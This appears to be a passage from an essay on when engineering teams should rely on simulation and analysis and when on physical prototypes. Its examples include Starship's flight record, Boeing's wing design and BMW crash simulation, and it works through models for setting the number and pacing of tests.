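Nobody publishes an equivalent figure for Starship's analysis. The closest is the $185 million rise in engineering costs in 2025, which must include much besides simulation and review. A team usually has to estimate the cost of analysis from its own staffing.

Suppose 100 engineers spend six months on a set of simulations, and each costs $300,000 a year including overheads. Their time costs $15 million. Computing might add $3 million, and formal reviews another $2 million, since the engineers must prepare for them and senior people must stop other work to attend. That brings the direct cost to $20 million. If 400 colleagues at the same rate spend two of those months waiting for the answer, their time costs another $20 million, and the true cost is $40 million.

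Waiting can easily become the largest cost. At Starship's 2025 spending rate, an analysis that held up the whole programme for two months would cost over $400 million, more than the cost of four vehicles at $90 million each. A company in SpaceX's position therefore has good reason to launch what it has, as long as it can survive a failure and the launch lets people keep working. If everyone then waits two months for a crash investigation, the company pays for both the vehicle and the delay.

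Prototyping and analysis both cost less when other people don't have to wait for them. Engineers can simulate re-entry while the factory builds the next vehicle. But if they find a serious fault when the vehicle is half-finished, the factory may have to scrap it, so the time saved has to be worth that risk.

In the worked example, the prototype beat the analysis by 33 before counting the cost of delay. If each month of waiting costs the programme 10, that advantage disappears when the prototype takes 3.3 months longer than the analysis. A prototype that takes a year to build would have to be worth far more than the one in the example to beat the analysis, but a team that can print parts in a few weeks may find a prototype both quicker and more informative.

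The other large cost of relying on analysis is the extra redesign needed when a team finds a fault late that earlier testing would have caught. In the example, the analysis missed 14 more flaws per 100 designs than the prototype did, and each late flaw cost 450 more than an early one. Relying on the analysis alone therefore added an avoidable cost of 63 per design, six times the price of the analysis. If the expected cost after each choice already includes late failures, as in the earlier table, adding the 63 to the price would count it twice.

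Changes become more expensive as a team does more work around the old design. The thrust-chamber project at Stennis is a small example. The customer first planned to test a complete upright stage. In November 2001, when the project had spent about $505,000, a problem with the stage's tanks led the team to move to another stand and test the engine alone. By the following July it had spent $2.6 million, mostly on preparing the second stand. If the team had found the problem in July instead, it could have wasted up to five times as much money, though the engineers might have been able to reuse some of the equipment.

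A programme that tests early still has to pay to alter its factory when the design changes if, like SpaceX, it builds the factory before settling the design. The more it has invested in production, the more each change costs. So a manager should count this cost for prototyping as well as for analysis, and expect it to grow as the programme gets closer to selling a product.

### Comparing whole programmes

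Because these costs are hard to separate, some comparisons use the total cost of finished programmes instead. A well-known example is Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket. SpaceX spent $90 million developing its small predecessor, Falcon 1, and another $300 million on the first Falcon 9, according to Payload. In 2011 NASA estimated that it would have spent up to $4 billion to develop the same rocket, about ten times SpaceX's total.

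NASA's figure came from a cost model, which predicts what a new vehicle will cost from the features of its parts and the cost of earlier government vehicles, so the comparison is between a real programme and a hypothetical one. When the estimators assumed a more commercial way of working, their figure fell to about $1.7 billion, so more than half of the gap depends on how the government buys rockets. The model cannot show how much of the rest comes from testing, because SpaceX also made more of its own parts and had fewer layers of management than NASA's usual contractors. Falcon 9 reached orbit on its first attempt in 2010, so SpaceX did not save money on that version by blowing up a series of rockets. If it learned cheaply from failures, it did so on Falcon 1, which failed three times before it succeeded.

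*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) uses a much larger sample, comparing 203 NASA and SpaceX missions on cost, speed and schedule. SpaceX was about ten times cheaper and twice as fast, with almost no cost overruns. Ansar and Flyvbjerg attribute this to SpaceX building on a repeatable platform, while NASA tends to design each project afresh. Their explanation supports repeating a design, which helps a company whether it developed that design through analysis or by breaking prototypes.

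The two organisations also do different work. NASA sends single craft to other planets and has carried crews since the 1960s, while most SpaceX flights put satellites into orbit on a rocket that has flown hundreds of times. Designers of a probe built for one mission have little to repeat. Payload describes Falcon 9 as "multiple orders of magnitude" cheaper to develop than any NASA rocket, but by its own inflation-adjusted figures, the Space Launch System cost 43 times as much and the Apollo launchers about 180 times as much. Those rockets are also much larger and were built to send people to the Moon.

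India's state space agency came closer to SpaceX's cost, developing its LVM3 rocket for about $580 million at today's prices, against $554 million for Falcon 1 and the first Falcon 9 together. Wages in India are much lower, so the two programmes were not equally efficient, but a government agency can evidently develop a rocket for about that much.

The Falcon figures look even smaller because they leave out earlier work that SpaceX built on. The $300 million spent on Falcon 9 was enough only because Falcon 1 already existed, and the Merlin engine that powered both rockets drew on an injector design from the Apollo lunar lander. SpaceX then spent about $1 billion more to make Falcon 9 reusable and $500 million on Falcon Heavy, bringing the total to $1.9 billion. Any comparison with a government programme depends on where each programme is taken to begin and end, and that choice can change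 the cost ratio by a factor of five.

Starship is the best test of whether SpaceX's way of working is cheap in itself. SpaceX has spent about 38 times as much on it as on Falcon 1 and the first Falcon 9, despite having more experience and being more willing to lose vehicles. Starship is far larger, and SpaceX wants to reuse all of it. The difficulty of the goal has evidently affected the cost more than the method has.

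A last problem is that people compare SpaceX, which succeeded, with everyone else. Payload's 2024 list includes three American rocket companies that had not yet reached orbit: ABL had raised $461 million, Relativity $1.3 billion and Stoke $175 million. The total, $1.9 billion, is about five times what SpaceX spent to develop Falcon 1 and the first Falcon 9. Money raised is not all money spent, and some of these companies may still succeed. But a manager starting a programme doesn't know whether it will succeed, so she should estimate its cost from all the companies that tried. If one in four similar programmes works and each costs $400 million, investors spend an average of $1.6 billion per working rocket, close to the $1.7 billion that NASA's model gave for a commercial approach.

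## Judging how far the calculations can be trusted

In the worked example, the analysis became as cost-effective as the prototype when it could find about 78% of flaws. A real team has to estimate what percentage its own analysis would find. It can start by separating two kinds of uncertainty, because more calculation reduces only one of them.

### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the equations

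Suppose engineers calculate the load at which a metal bracket will break, but they do not know the exact strength of the alloy because batches vary. They can deal with this uncertainty about an input by routine work. They pull a few dozen samples apart, find strengths between 400 and 440 megapascals, and repeat the calculation with values across that range. If even the weakest bracket carries the required load, the variation in the alloy doesn't matter.

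Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the equations describe the real bracket. For example, a nearby pump might shake the bracket until the metal cracks from fatigue after some weeks, and the engineers may have left fatigue out of their equations. Another ten thousand runs would not help, because the shaking would be missing from all of them, and the answers would agree closely but be wrong.

A large simulation may also take days to run, so engineers have time for only a few runs and must guess the results for settings they didn't try. *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* treats this as a separate source of uncertainty, alongside the inputs and the gap between the simulator and the real system. A bigger computer reduces this uncertainty by allowing more runs, but only physical tests can reveal the gap.

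### Reality as simulation plus discrepancy

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, gave statisticians a way to estimate the inputs and the gap together. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* calls it the canonical approach. In its simplest form it is one line:

measurement = *M*(*x*, *u*\*) + *δ*(*x*) + *e*.

Here *x* is the test conditions, such as speed or thrust, and *M* is the simulation. The uncertain inputs have best values *u*\*, which stay the same in every test. The discrepancy *δ*(*x*) is the error that remains in the simulation when its inputs are set to those values, and it can change with the conditions. The true result is the simulation's output plus the discrepancy, and the last term, *e*, is instrument error.

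The engineers start with a prior for the inputs and another for the discrepancy, run some physical tests, and update both by Bayes' theorem. The prior for the discrepancy has to cover a whole curve, so Kennedy and O'Hagan use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves in which errors are probably similar at similar conditions and mostly unrelated at very different ones.

Vaidyanathan's slides, *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, describe an application to a formula that predicts where radioactive material lands after an accidental release. Its inputs include the wind, the height and duration of the release, and the speed at which the material settles. The formula takes very little computation, but it describes a smooth, regular plume, while real wind shifts and real ground is uneven, so no choice of inputs makes it exactly right.

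An invented example shows how far a test result reaches. Engineers simulate how much heat flows into the wall of a rocket engine. Before any test, they think the simulation is about as likely to be too high as too low, with a standard deviation of 10%. They also judge that its errors at two thrust levels are closely related if the levels are much less than 50 tonnes apart. They fire an engine at 100 tonnes of thrust and measure 8% more heat than they predicted. With a standard bell-shaped rule for how the relation fades with distance, their view of the simulation becomes:

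| Thrust (tonnes) | Best estimate of the missing heat | Remaining doubt (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | close to 0 |
| 125 | 7% | 4.7% |
| 150 | 5% | 8.0% |
| 200 | 1% | 9.9% |
| 250 | 0% | 10.0% |

The 1% at 200 tonnes means the engineers learned almost nothing from the firing about an engine of that size. Their estimate is back to what it was before the firing, so the 1% is no reason for confidence.

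For a planned 200-tonne engine, repeating the firing at 100 tonnes leaves the uncertainty at 9.9%. A firing at 125 tonnes reduces it to 8.9%, one at 150 tonnes to 7.4%, and one at 200 tonnes removes nearly all of it. A test far outside the conditions already tried is therefore the most useful, as long as the product will operate in those conditions and the result could change a decision.

Even the 10% may be too low, because the calculation assumes that errors change smoothly. If the coolant starts to boil at 180 tonnes, the error can jump, and firings at lower thrust would not have revealed this.

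One test also cannot show whether the 8% comes from a wrong input or from an effect the simulation leaves out. The wall may be rougher than the engineers assumed, which might add about 8% at every thrust. Or the injector may be throwing hot streaks at the wall, an effect that could double by 200 tonnes. If the engineers adjust the roughness until the simulation matches the test, it may still be badly wrong about the next engine. To tell the two explanations apart, they can measure the roughness directly or fire at a second thrust level.

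### What to ask about a simulation

Few teams work out a full discrepancy curve, but any manager can ask what her engineers have checked the simulation against. She needs a list of physical tests, with the predicted and measured values side by side. Predictions the engineers wrote down before a test are much stronger evidence than ones they fitted afterwards. Agreement with another simulation is weak evidence if both use the same equations.

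She should then ask whether the new design lies within the range of those tests in size, speed, temperature, material, method of manufacture and type of failure. Checking a simulation against a hundred aluminium parts doesn't show that it is accurate for carbon fibre, even if the new part has the same shape and carries the same load.

Finally, she should ask how the parts affect one another. Engineers may model each part accurately but guess the load or temperature it receives from the neighbouring part. For example, air pushing up on an aircraft's wing bends and twists it, which changes the airflow and therefore the push. An engineer who calculates the air forces on a rigid wing and passes them to a structural engineer will miss this feedback. Boeing's engineers included it by coupling a flow simulation to a structural one.

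If the answers are good on all three points, analysis can replace many tests. Boeing's wings are the usual example.

### Fewer wings in the wind tunnel

Doug Ball, a chief engineer at Boeing, recalled in the Council on Competitiveness' *Boeing Catches a Lift with High Performance Computing* (2009) that the company built and tested about 77 wings for the 767 in the 1980s. For recent aircraft such as the 787 and the 747-8, it had to design only seven. The engineers simulated the rest with computational fluid dynamics (CFD), which calculates how air moves around a shape.

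Boeing's own counts of the wing designs it tested in wind tunnels vary. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) charts a fall from 77 wings to 11 across several aircraft. Boeing (2003) reported more than 50 configurations for the 767 and expected no more than a dozen for the 7E7, later named the 787. Boeing (2004) said it had tested as many as 60 designs in the past. These figures imply a fall of roughly fourfold to sevenfold. Boeing had an aircraft or a computing programme to promote, but its figures agree that the number fell, and even a fourfold fall is large.

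Total wind-tunnel testing fell by only about half, according to Ball. His slides still describe an "extensive" tunnel programme for the 787 and list tunnels in nine cities. Boeing had largely stopped using tunnels to search for a good wing, but it still used them to check the wing it chose. It also used tunnels alongside CFD to design the flaps and slats, which extend from the wing during take-off and landing, when airflow is much harder to predict than in cruise.

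The discrepancy term explains why the search was easier to hand over. Suppose CFD makes the drag of every similar wing 3% too low. The engineers would get every wing's fuel consumption wrong but still rank the wings correctly, because the error is the same for each. A team can therefore trust a simulation to choose between similar designs well before it can trust it to show that a design meets a fixed requirement.

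Some questions involve almost no model uncertainty. Whether a pipe and a beam occupy the same space is a matter of geometry, which a computer can get right without any theory of how metal breaks. Boeing's engineers used digital models of the 777, instead of the full-size mock-ups of earlier aircraft, to see whether thousands of parts would fit together. According to the case study *Boeing 777*, requests for engineering changes fell from 6,000 to 600.

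### Crashing cars on a computer

Crash simulation developed more slowly, because a crash involves crumpling metal, tearing welds and an airbag unfolding around a person. In the finite element method, engineers divide the car into many small pieces and calculate the forces between neighbouring pieces over tiny time steps.

*The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D*, by Thomke and two colleagues, traces 35 years of crash simulation through 29 interviews with experts at all the major German carmakers and at American universities. It divides the history into five phases, each of which greatly changed either how much work engineers got done or what problems they could solve. Interviews are good evidence of how the work changed, but weaker evidence of how much money simulation saved.

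The Christian Science Monitor's *Making jet engines fail, life jackets float, and cars crash by computer* describes how US Electricar designed a tray to hold the batteries in its electric car. The usual cycle of testing and altering would have taken six months and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Instead, its engineers simulated crashes of five designs and had a tray in two weeks for about $25,000, which they then confirmed in a real crash test. The company's engineer said the simulations were not fully accurate, but the real test made up for this, and the company needed only one.

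BMW now does this on a far larger scale. Its engineers ran about 90,000 crash simulations for the latest 7 Series, according to BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (2026). One simulation can take about 30 hours on some 300 processors, which would cost $450 at an assumed five cents per processor-hour. If all 90,000 had been that large, they would have cost about $40 million, the price of 135 physical prototypes at an assumed $300,000 each. No carmaker could learn as much about small design changes by crashing 135 prototypes.

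Germany's motor transport authority now accepts some of BMW's simulations as equivalent to certain physical tests that a new car must pass before it goes on sale. BMW had first spent around twenty years checking its simulations against real crashes, and outside inspectors had audited the method. Frank Bauer, who leads the simulation work, says the simulations have gone from a rough tool for comparisons to a reliable source of absolute figures. One would expect them to be useful for comparisons first, because errors shared by two simulations tend to cancel when their results are compared.

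That long record applies to cars much like the ones BMW crashed. A team working for the American road safety agency NHTSA designed a carbon-fibre version of the pillar between a car's front and rear doors, then built and tested a prototype to validate its predictions. The part was 60% lighter than the metal one and met the side-impact requirements, but the team listed its models of the material among the study's limitations.

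### The join in the 787's wing

Boeing also changed material with the 787, whose wings are mostly carbon fibre, and it combined calculation with testing. Boeing (2006) described a test programme that began with small samples of the material, moved on to small and medium-sized pieces of structure, and ended with complete airframes. The engineers calculated how much load the wing could bear and where it would break. Smithsonian Magazine's *Then & Now Under Stress* reports that they analysed 9,000 points of stress, 2,000 of them on each wing, and that Boeing tested a full-scale wing box, the main beam inside the wing, to destruction. Mark Jenks, a Boeing vice president, described the basis of certification as "analysis supported by test".

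In May 2009 engineers in Everett, Washington, began bending up the wings of a complete airframe to reach limit load, the greatest load the aircraft should ever meet in service. Certification requires the structure to survive 150% of that load. Just above limit load, with the wings bent up about 18 feet, layers of carbon fibre began to separate where the wing joins the body, according to Aerospace Testing International. Boeing's computer models had not predicted the separation.

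The damage was at the ends of 17 stiffening rods that run along the upper skin of each wing. The rods ended where the wing, made by Mitsubishi, joined the central section, made by Fuji. Titanium fasteners did not transfer the load across the join as the designers had intended, so it concentrated at the ends of the rods and peeled them away from the skin.

Boeing blamed manufacturing, which would mean the engineers had the right equations but the wrong inputs, because the factory had built the join differently from the drawings. Insiders spoke of a design flaw, which would mean the equations missed how the load would concentrate in the join even if it was built as drawn. Either way, every calculation that assumed a sound join was wrong in the same place.

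The repair reshaped the rod ends and added fittings at 34 places. The airframe reached limit load without damage on 30 November, and the 787 first flew on 15 December, seven months after the failed test. On 28 March 2010 Boeing loaded the wings to 150% of limit load, bending them up by about 25 feet. Boeing (2010) described the first results as positive but said it needed more analysis before it could call the test a success, so even then the engineers were comparing measurements with predictions.

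On the same aircraft, CFD let Boeing try far fewer wings, but structural analysis missed a fault that could have grounded the fleet. Air flows over carbon fibre much as it flows over aluminium, so the engineers' experience with earlier wings still applied. The bonded carbon-fibre join between two companies' parts was new, and a crack between layers is a different kind of failure from a tear in metal. Testing the join alone might have revealed the fault more cheaply, but only if the engineers had known how the whole airframe would load it, and they had calculated that wrongly.

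### Small models of large machines

Between a calculation and a full-size test, engineers can build a small copy. Whether its behaviour predicts that of the large machine depends on certain ratios. For an aircraft, one is the Mach number, the speed divided by the speed of sound. Another is the Reynolds number:

*Re* = density × speed × length / viscosity.

The Reynolds number compares the air's momentum with its stickiness, and the Mach number compares its speed with the speed of sound. If a scale model has the same shape as the aircraft and both ratios match, the air flows around it in the same pattern, so engineers can scale up the forces they measure.

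The wind-tunnel model of Starship is 1.2% of full size, or 1/83. In ordinary air at the same speed, its Mach number is right but its Reynolds number is 83 times too small. Blowing the air faster to correct the Reynolds number would make the Mach number wrong. Engineers can compress or chill the gas to make it denser, which raises the Reynolds number, but usually not enough to match full scale. When Boeing developed the 777, its engineers tested models at Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million and extrapolated to cruising flight at 40 to 50 million. Extrapolating from several test points is much safer than from one, but they were still predicting about three times beyond their highest test. AI developers face the same problem when they use scaling laws fitted to small training runs to predict a large one.

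A mismatch in Reynolds number strongly affects where air breaks away from a wing, and so the speed at which the wing stalls, but it has much less effect on lift in smooth flow. A good engineer therefore trusts a wind tunnel's measurement of lift in smooth flow, but corrects or ignores its measurement of stall speed.

Shipbuilders have combined model tests with calculations since the nineteenth century. To make the same pattern of waves as the full-size ship, a model 25 times shorter must travel at a fifth of the speed. Its Reynolds number is then 125 times smaller than the ship's, so friction makes up too large a share of its drag. The British engineer William Froude measured the drag on the model and subtracted the friction he had calculated for it. He then scaled up the rest, which he could not calculate, and added the friction he had calculated for the ship.

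Structures are easier to misjudge from a scale model. A one-tenth scale model of a bridge, made of the same material, has a thousandth of the real bridge's weight and a hundredth of its cross-section, so its own weight causes only a tenth of the stress. The model can stand even if the real bridge would collapse.

Rocket engines have the same trouble with combustion instability, which Tory Bruno said could appear at a new scale. Sound waves cross the combustion chamber and grow if the fuel burns in time with them. Doubling the chamber's width halves the frequency of the waves, but the time the fuel takes to mix and burn depends mostly on the size of the injector's holes, which may not change. A small chamber can therefore run smoothly while a large one with the same injector design shakes itself apart. The surest way to match both the wave frequency and the burning time is to fire a full-size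 chamber.

### Simulation keeps improving

Someone who favours analysis can reply that these limits are temporary. As computers get faster and engineers add the missing effects, a team may only need to simulate the kind of machine it had to break a decade earlier. The wing and car examples support this. Ball said that engineers checked six or seven load cases for the Boeing 707 and thousands for Boeing's recent aircraft. BMW Group (2026) is working with Mistral AI on using artificial intelligence to analyse virtual crashes faster.

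The best time to switch from simulation to prototypes also comes later as simulation becomes cheaper and more accurate, and a team then needs fewer prototypes. Thomke compiled data on the design of electronic systems built around integrated circuits. *Get It Wrong the First Time, Says Harvard Professor* (INFORMS, 1998) reports that he concluded firms could save millions of dollars by switching at the best point.

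Better simulation does not necessarily mean that prototypes will disappear. Ball wrote in his 2008 slides that engineers in 1980 had the equations but not the hardware. By 2008 the hardware was much better, but they still could not solve every problem they cared about. He hoped that "certification by simulation" would replace certification by demonstration, and asked when. In 2026 BMW announced something similar for certain crash tests. But all the major carmakers still combine simulation with physical testing, according to the engineering association NAFEMS.

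Designers also offset some of the improvement in simulation by moving to designs that are harder to predict. A company that can simulate aluminium wings very well has less to gain from another aluminium wing, so it tries carbon fibre, where its simulation has a shorter track record. The team may then be as uncertain as before, though the aircraft is better.

Simulation also improves partly because engineers compare it with tests. A company that cancels its tests because the simulation has been right stops collecting the evidence that would show when it goes wrong. Ball also worried about where engineers would get their "gut feel" if they simulated more and tested less. A few physical tests at the edge of the range already tested, with the predictions written down first, can keep supplying that evidence at much less than the cost of the old programme.

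## Setting the number, order and pace of tests

A manager who knows that the next test is worth running still has to decide how many tests to run in the whole programme, whether to run them at the same time or one after another, and how soon each should follow the last.

### The square-root rule

Suppose engineers work on a design for a year and run *n* evenly spaced tests, the last one at the end. Faults enter the design at a steady rate, and each test exposes every fault present at that moment. The work needed to remove a fault grows in proportion to how long it has been there, because other engineers keep building on top of it.

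With a single test at the end, a fault waits six months on average before anyone finds it. With two tests it waits three months, and with *n* tests it waits 6/*n* months. So if late discovery costs *A* in a programme with one test, it costs *A*/*n* in a programme with *n* tests. *A* is the avoidable cost. If each test costs *c*, then

total cost = *nc* + *A*/*n*.

The two terms always multiply to *Ac*, whatever *n* is, and two numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting *nc* equal to *A*/*n* gives

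*n* = √(*A*/*c*).

*Sequential Testing in Product Development* (Thomke and Bell, 2001) derives this result from a simple form of a more general model. It compares the result to the formula shops use to decide how much stock to order at a time, which balances the cost of placing many orders against the cost of storing large ones.

With an avoidable cost of 900, the rule gives:

| Price of a test | Best number of tests | Spent on tests | Late redesign that remains | Total |
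|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| 25 | 6 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

When the price of a test falls by a factor of 100, the team should run ten times as many tests, and it will still spend only a tenth as much on them. A team that starts printing its prototypes but doesn't test more often therefore loses part of the gain.

The avoidable cost is hard to estimate, but the rule works fairly well even with a bad estimate. At a price of 25 per test, running either three or twelve tests costs 375 in total, only 25% more than running the best number, six. A manager would have to misjudge the avoidable cost by a factor of four to make an error that large. A team that ignored the rule and ran only one test at a price of 1 would pay 901 instead of 60.

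The cost of each test has to include the cost of any delay it causes to the programme. If a test costs 1 to run and the delay costs another 24, the best number of tests falls from 30 to 6.

The rule also depends on how quickly faults become more expensive. If the cost of a fault grows with the square of the time it has been in the design, late redesign costs *A*/*n*² and the best number of tests is the cube root of 2*A*/*c*. At a price of 1 per test, the best number is 12 instead of 30, because the first few tests remove most of the redesign cost.

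### Whether the tests find the same faults

The most doubtful assumption is that each test exposes every fault present. Real tests miss some, and the best choice of tests depends heavily on whether the next test would miss the same ones. Thomke and Bell found that if successive tests are refinements of one another, managers should put their money into a few high-fidelity tests. If the tests find problems independently, a larger number of cheaper, lower-fidelity tests may be better.

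Suppose a cheap test costs 10 and finds half of the faults in a design, while an expensive one costs 40 and finds 90%. Four cheap tests cost the same as one expensive test. If each cheap test has an independent 50% chance of finding any given fault, the four together miss one fault in sixteen on average and find 94%, so they are the better choice. If all four detect the same half of the faults, the last three find nothing new and the total stays at 50%.

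Most cases are in between, and they favour the expensive test more than one might expect. Four cheap tests beat the expensive one only if less than about 5% of the faults would escape the cheap test however often the team repeated it. Firing an engine four times on the same stand at the same thrust is close to running one test four times. A vibration test, a leak check, a cold start and a full-power firing have much less in common, so they are more likely to be worth their price.

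### Together or in turn

Thomke and Bell's simple rule sets the number of tests but not whether to run several at once. Loch and colleagues studied that choice for a team with a list of candidate designs, exactly one of which is best. In their basic model, a test shows for certain whether a candidate is the best one, and the team stops once it finds the best one. Each test has a price, and each round of testing adds a fixed delay, however many tests it includes. Testing is sequential if the result of one test can change the plan for the next, and parallel if the team has already committed to the plan.

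Take 20 equally likely candidates, a price of 10 per test and a delay cost of 10 per round. Testing them one at a time takes 10.5 tests on average, each with its own delay, and costs 210. Testing all 20 at once also costs 210, because the team pays for 20 tests and waits once. The best plan has five rounds:

| Round | Candidates tested | Chance that the team needs this round | Cost of the round | Expected cost |
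|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 100% | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 5 | 70% | 60 | 42 |
| 3 | 4 | 45% | 50 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 25% | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 2 | 10% | 30 | 3 |

The total is 147.5, about 30% less than with either extreme. The team runs an average of 12.25 tests, compared with 10.5 if it ran them one at a time, but it waits for an average of only 2.5 rounds instead of 10.5.

The batches shrink by one candidate each time because a round of delay costs as much as a test. Adding a candidate to an early batch may waste a test, because another candidate in that batch may turn out to be the best, and this risk grows with batch size. Leaving the candidate for later may add a round of waiting. By Loch and colleagues' formula, these risks balance for equally likely candidates when each batch is smaller than the one before by the delay cost divided by the cost of a test, here 10/10, or one candidate.

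If the price of a test falls to 1, each batch should be ten smaller than the one before, so the team tests 15 candidates and then, if necessary, the other 5. This costs 28.75 on average, compared with 30 for testing all 20 at once. The formula for the number of rounds gives a single round here because it treats candidates as a continuous quantity and rounds down. In practice the two plans are equally good. Many managers would prefer the single round because it always costs 30, while the two-round plan costs 25 three times out of four and 40 otherwise.

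Testing all 20 at once is strictly the cheapest plan only if a round of waiting costs more than 19 times as much as a test, and testing one at a time is strictly the cheapest only if a test costs more than 19 times as much as a round of waiting. Most programmes fall between these extremes and should test in batches.

Engineers who already have a favourite design should lean towards testing one at a time. Loch and colleagues give the example of a door lock with three possible shapes, which the designer thinks have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being the best. If each test costs 10 and each round of testing costs another 10 in delay, testing the shapes one at a time in that order costs 30 on average, against 32 if she tests the first two together. If she thought all three equally likely, she should test two together, then the third if neither is the best.

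New technology can favour either larger batches or testing one after another. When drug companies found ways to make and screen compounds far more cheaply, they went from testing perhaps five or ten compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands. Computer simulation of cars also made each test much faster, which favours testing one after another, because a team that gets its answer overnight loses little by waiting for it. If the price and the delay of each test both fall tenfold, the best batches stay the same and the whole search costs a tenth as much.

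### Parts that engineers can test separately

The number of tests also depends on whether the team can test parts of the design separately. If a door needs one of three handles and one of two locks, and the handle and lock don't affect each other, five tests cover every option. If they do affect each other, the team needs six tests, one for each combination.

The gap grows quickly. Loch and colleagues repeat the economist Herbert Simon's example of a burglar facing a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. He would have to try about half of the 100¹⁰ combinations to find the right one. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all.

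Rocket engineers can check some parts separately by firing engines alone and filling tanks on the ground, but some faults appear only when the parts work together in flight. SpaceX attributed the leaks that destroyed the upper stage on Starship's seventh flight to a "harmonic response", a vibration that had not shown up in earlier tests.

### When the tests are sometimes wrong

In their 1999 working paper, Loch and colleagues concluded that imperfect tests make parallel testing more attractive, but in the abstract they published in 2001, they wrote that imperfect tests make it less attractive. Readers can easily pick up the wrong version because the copy in the University of Pennsylvania's online repository has the 2001 abstract on its cover and the 1999 draft inside.

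The working paper argues that poorer tests call for more testing in parallel, because a team learns less from each test and so needs more rounds and pays for more delay. The proof in its appendix reaches the opposite result, that the best number of parallel tests rises as the tests get better. The published abstract agrees with the proof, so it is the version to quote as Loch and colleagues' final answer.

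But it does not hold in every case, as a small example in the working paper's model shows. Suppose two candidates are equally likely to be right, and the team must be 95% sure before it commits. With perfect tests, testing one candidate shows which is right, so testing both at once wastes a test. If each test is right only 90% of the time, one result leaves the team 90% sure, which is not enough. Two results that point to the same candidate make it 98.8% sure, and this happens 82% of the time. Otherwise the two results cancel out and the team has to start again. The team needs 2.44 tests on average whether it runs them singly or in pairs, but running them in pairs takes half as many rounds. Here the poorer tests favour parallel testing, as the working paper said.

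The proof reaches the opposite conclusion because it holds the cost of the remaining doubt fixed as the tests get worse. That assumption fails for a manager who must reach a set level of confidence, since poorer tests also make the remaining doubt more expensive to remove. She has good reason to run unreliable tests together, but a manager who can stop at any time and accept the remaining doubt may do better to buy fewer tests.

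### What counts as pace

In both models, the team understands a result as soon as it arrives. After a rocket crash, understanding the failure and preparing a fix can take longer than building the next vehicle, and the pace of testing depends on how long each takes.

Suppose a factory finishes a vehicle every six weeks, and the engineers need ten weeks to understand a failure and prepare a repair. If the factory waits for the repair before it starts the next vehicle, the team flies every 16 weeks. If the factory keeps building, the team can fly every six weeks, but the second flight leaves four weeks before the repair for the first is ready. The third flight can carry the repair if the engineers can fit it to a nearly complete vehicle. The first two flights are parallel tests by Loch and colleagues' definition, even though they leave six weeks apart. Flying the second vehicle without the repair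 is sensible if it is likely to get past the point where the first one failed. Otherwise, the team may lose a second vehicle to the same fault.

Regulatory review also takes up some of this time. After Starship's twelfth flight, in May 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration had to finish investigating the mishap before SpaceX could fly again. Aviation Week's *SpaceX Gears Up For Starship Flight Test July 16* (2026) reported that the agency had closed the investigation and that the next flight could take place as early as 16 July, 55 days after the previous one. Starship took off on 24 July.

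### Starship's flight record

SpaceX launched the complete rocket 15 times between April 2023 and November 2026, an average of one flight every 93 days.

| Flight | Date | Days since the last | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 April 2023 | – | Lost control before the stages separated |
| 2 | 18 November 2023 | 212 | Stages separated, then both blew up |
| 3 | 14 March 2024 | 117 | Upper stage reached space but did not survive re-entry |
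| 4 | 6 June 2024 | 84 | Both stages splashed down under control |
| 5 | 13 October 2024 | 129 | Tower caught the booster |
| 6 | 19 November 2024 | 37 | Upper stage relit an engine in space |
| 7 | 16 January 2025 | 58 | Upper stage failed during its first burn |
| 8 | 6 March 2025 | 49 | Upper stage failed during its first burn |
| 9 | 27 May 2025 | 82 | Upper stage finished its burn, then lost control |
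| 10 | 26 August 2025 | 91 | Upper stage released dummy satellites and splashed down |
| 11 | 13 October 2025 | 48 | Same again, with less heat damage |
| 12 | 22 May 2026 | 221 | Third version splashed down; booster hit the sea at speed |
| 13 | 24 July 2026 | 63 | Upper stage splashed down; booster hit the sea at speed |
| 14 | 28 September 2026 | 66 | First orbit |
| 15 | 13 November 2026 | 46 | Tower caught the upper stage; booster diverted to sea |

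The flight that ended with the first catch of an upper stage lasted about 22 and a half hours, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026), so the catch came on 14 November.

In November 2024 Kathy Lueders, who managed SpaceX's Texas base, said the company might fly as many as 25 times in 2025 and hoped to catch an upper stage within about six months. It flew five times that year, and the catch took two years. At 25 flights a year, SpaceX would have launched about every 15 days. If engineers had needed seven weeks to understand a failure, three more vehicles would have flown before they could fix the cause.

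In the 221 days between the eleventh and twelfth flights, SpaceX changed to the third version, but it also lost hardware on the ground. A test damaged the booster meant for the twelfth flight so badly that SpaceX had to scrap it. The tenth flight was also late because the upper stage built for it exploded on a test stand in June 2025.

SpaceX also got answers to some questions more slowly than the average interval suggests. Its engineers wanted to know how the upper stage's heat shield would behave during re-entry. They got good data from the sixth flight, in November 2024, but then lost the upper stage on the next three flights before it could make a controlled re-entry. The next useful heat shield data came from the tenth flight, 280 days (about nine months) after the sixth, whereas engineers working on the engines during the climb got a test every two months or so.

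Running many tests on one flight lowers the cost of each, provided the vehicle survives long enough to complete them. SpaceX deliberately left heat-shield tiles off some vehicles to see what would happen to the structure beneath. On Starship's fifteenth flight, three of the satellites it released carried cameras that scanned the heat shield. SpaceX used the pictures to help decide whether the vehicle was fit to return, according to IBTimes UK's *'Holy Grail of Spaceflight'*. Xinhua's *SpaceX launches 15th Starship flight test, booster fails to return* (2026) reported that controllers also had options for bringing it down early. SpaceX could therefore use the result of one test to help decide whether to run the next on the same flight.

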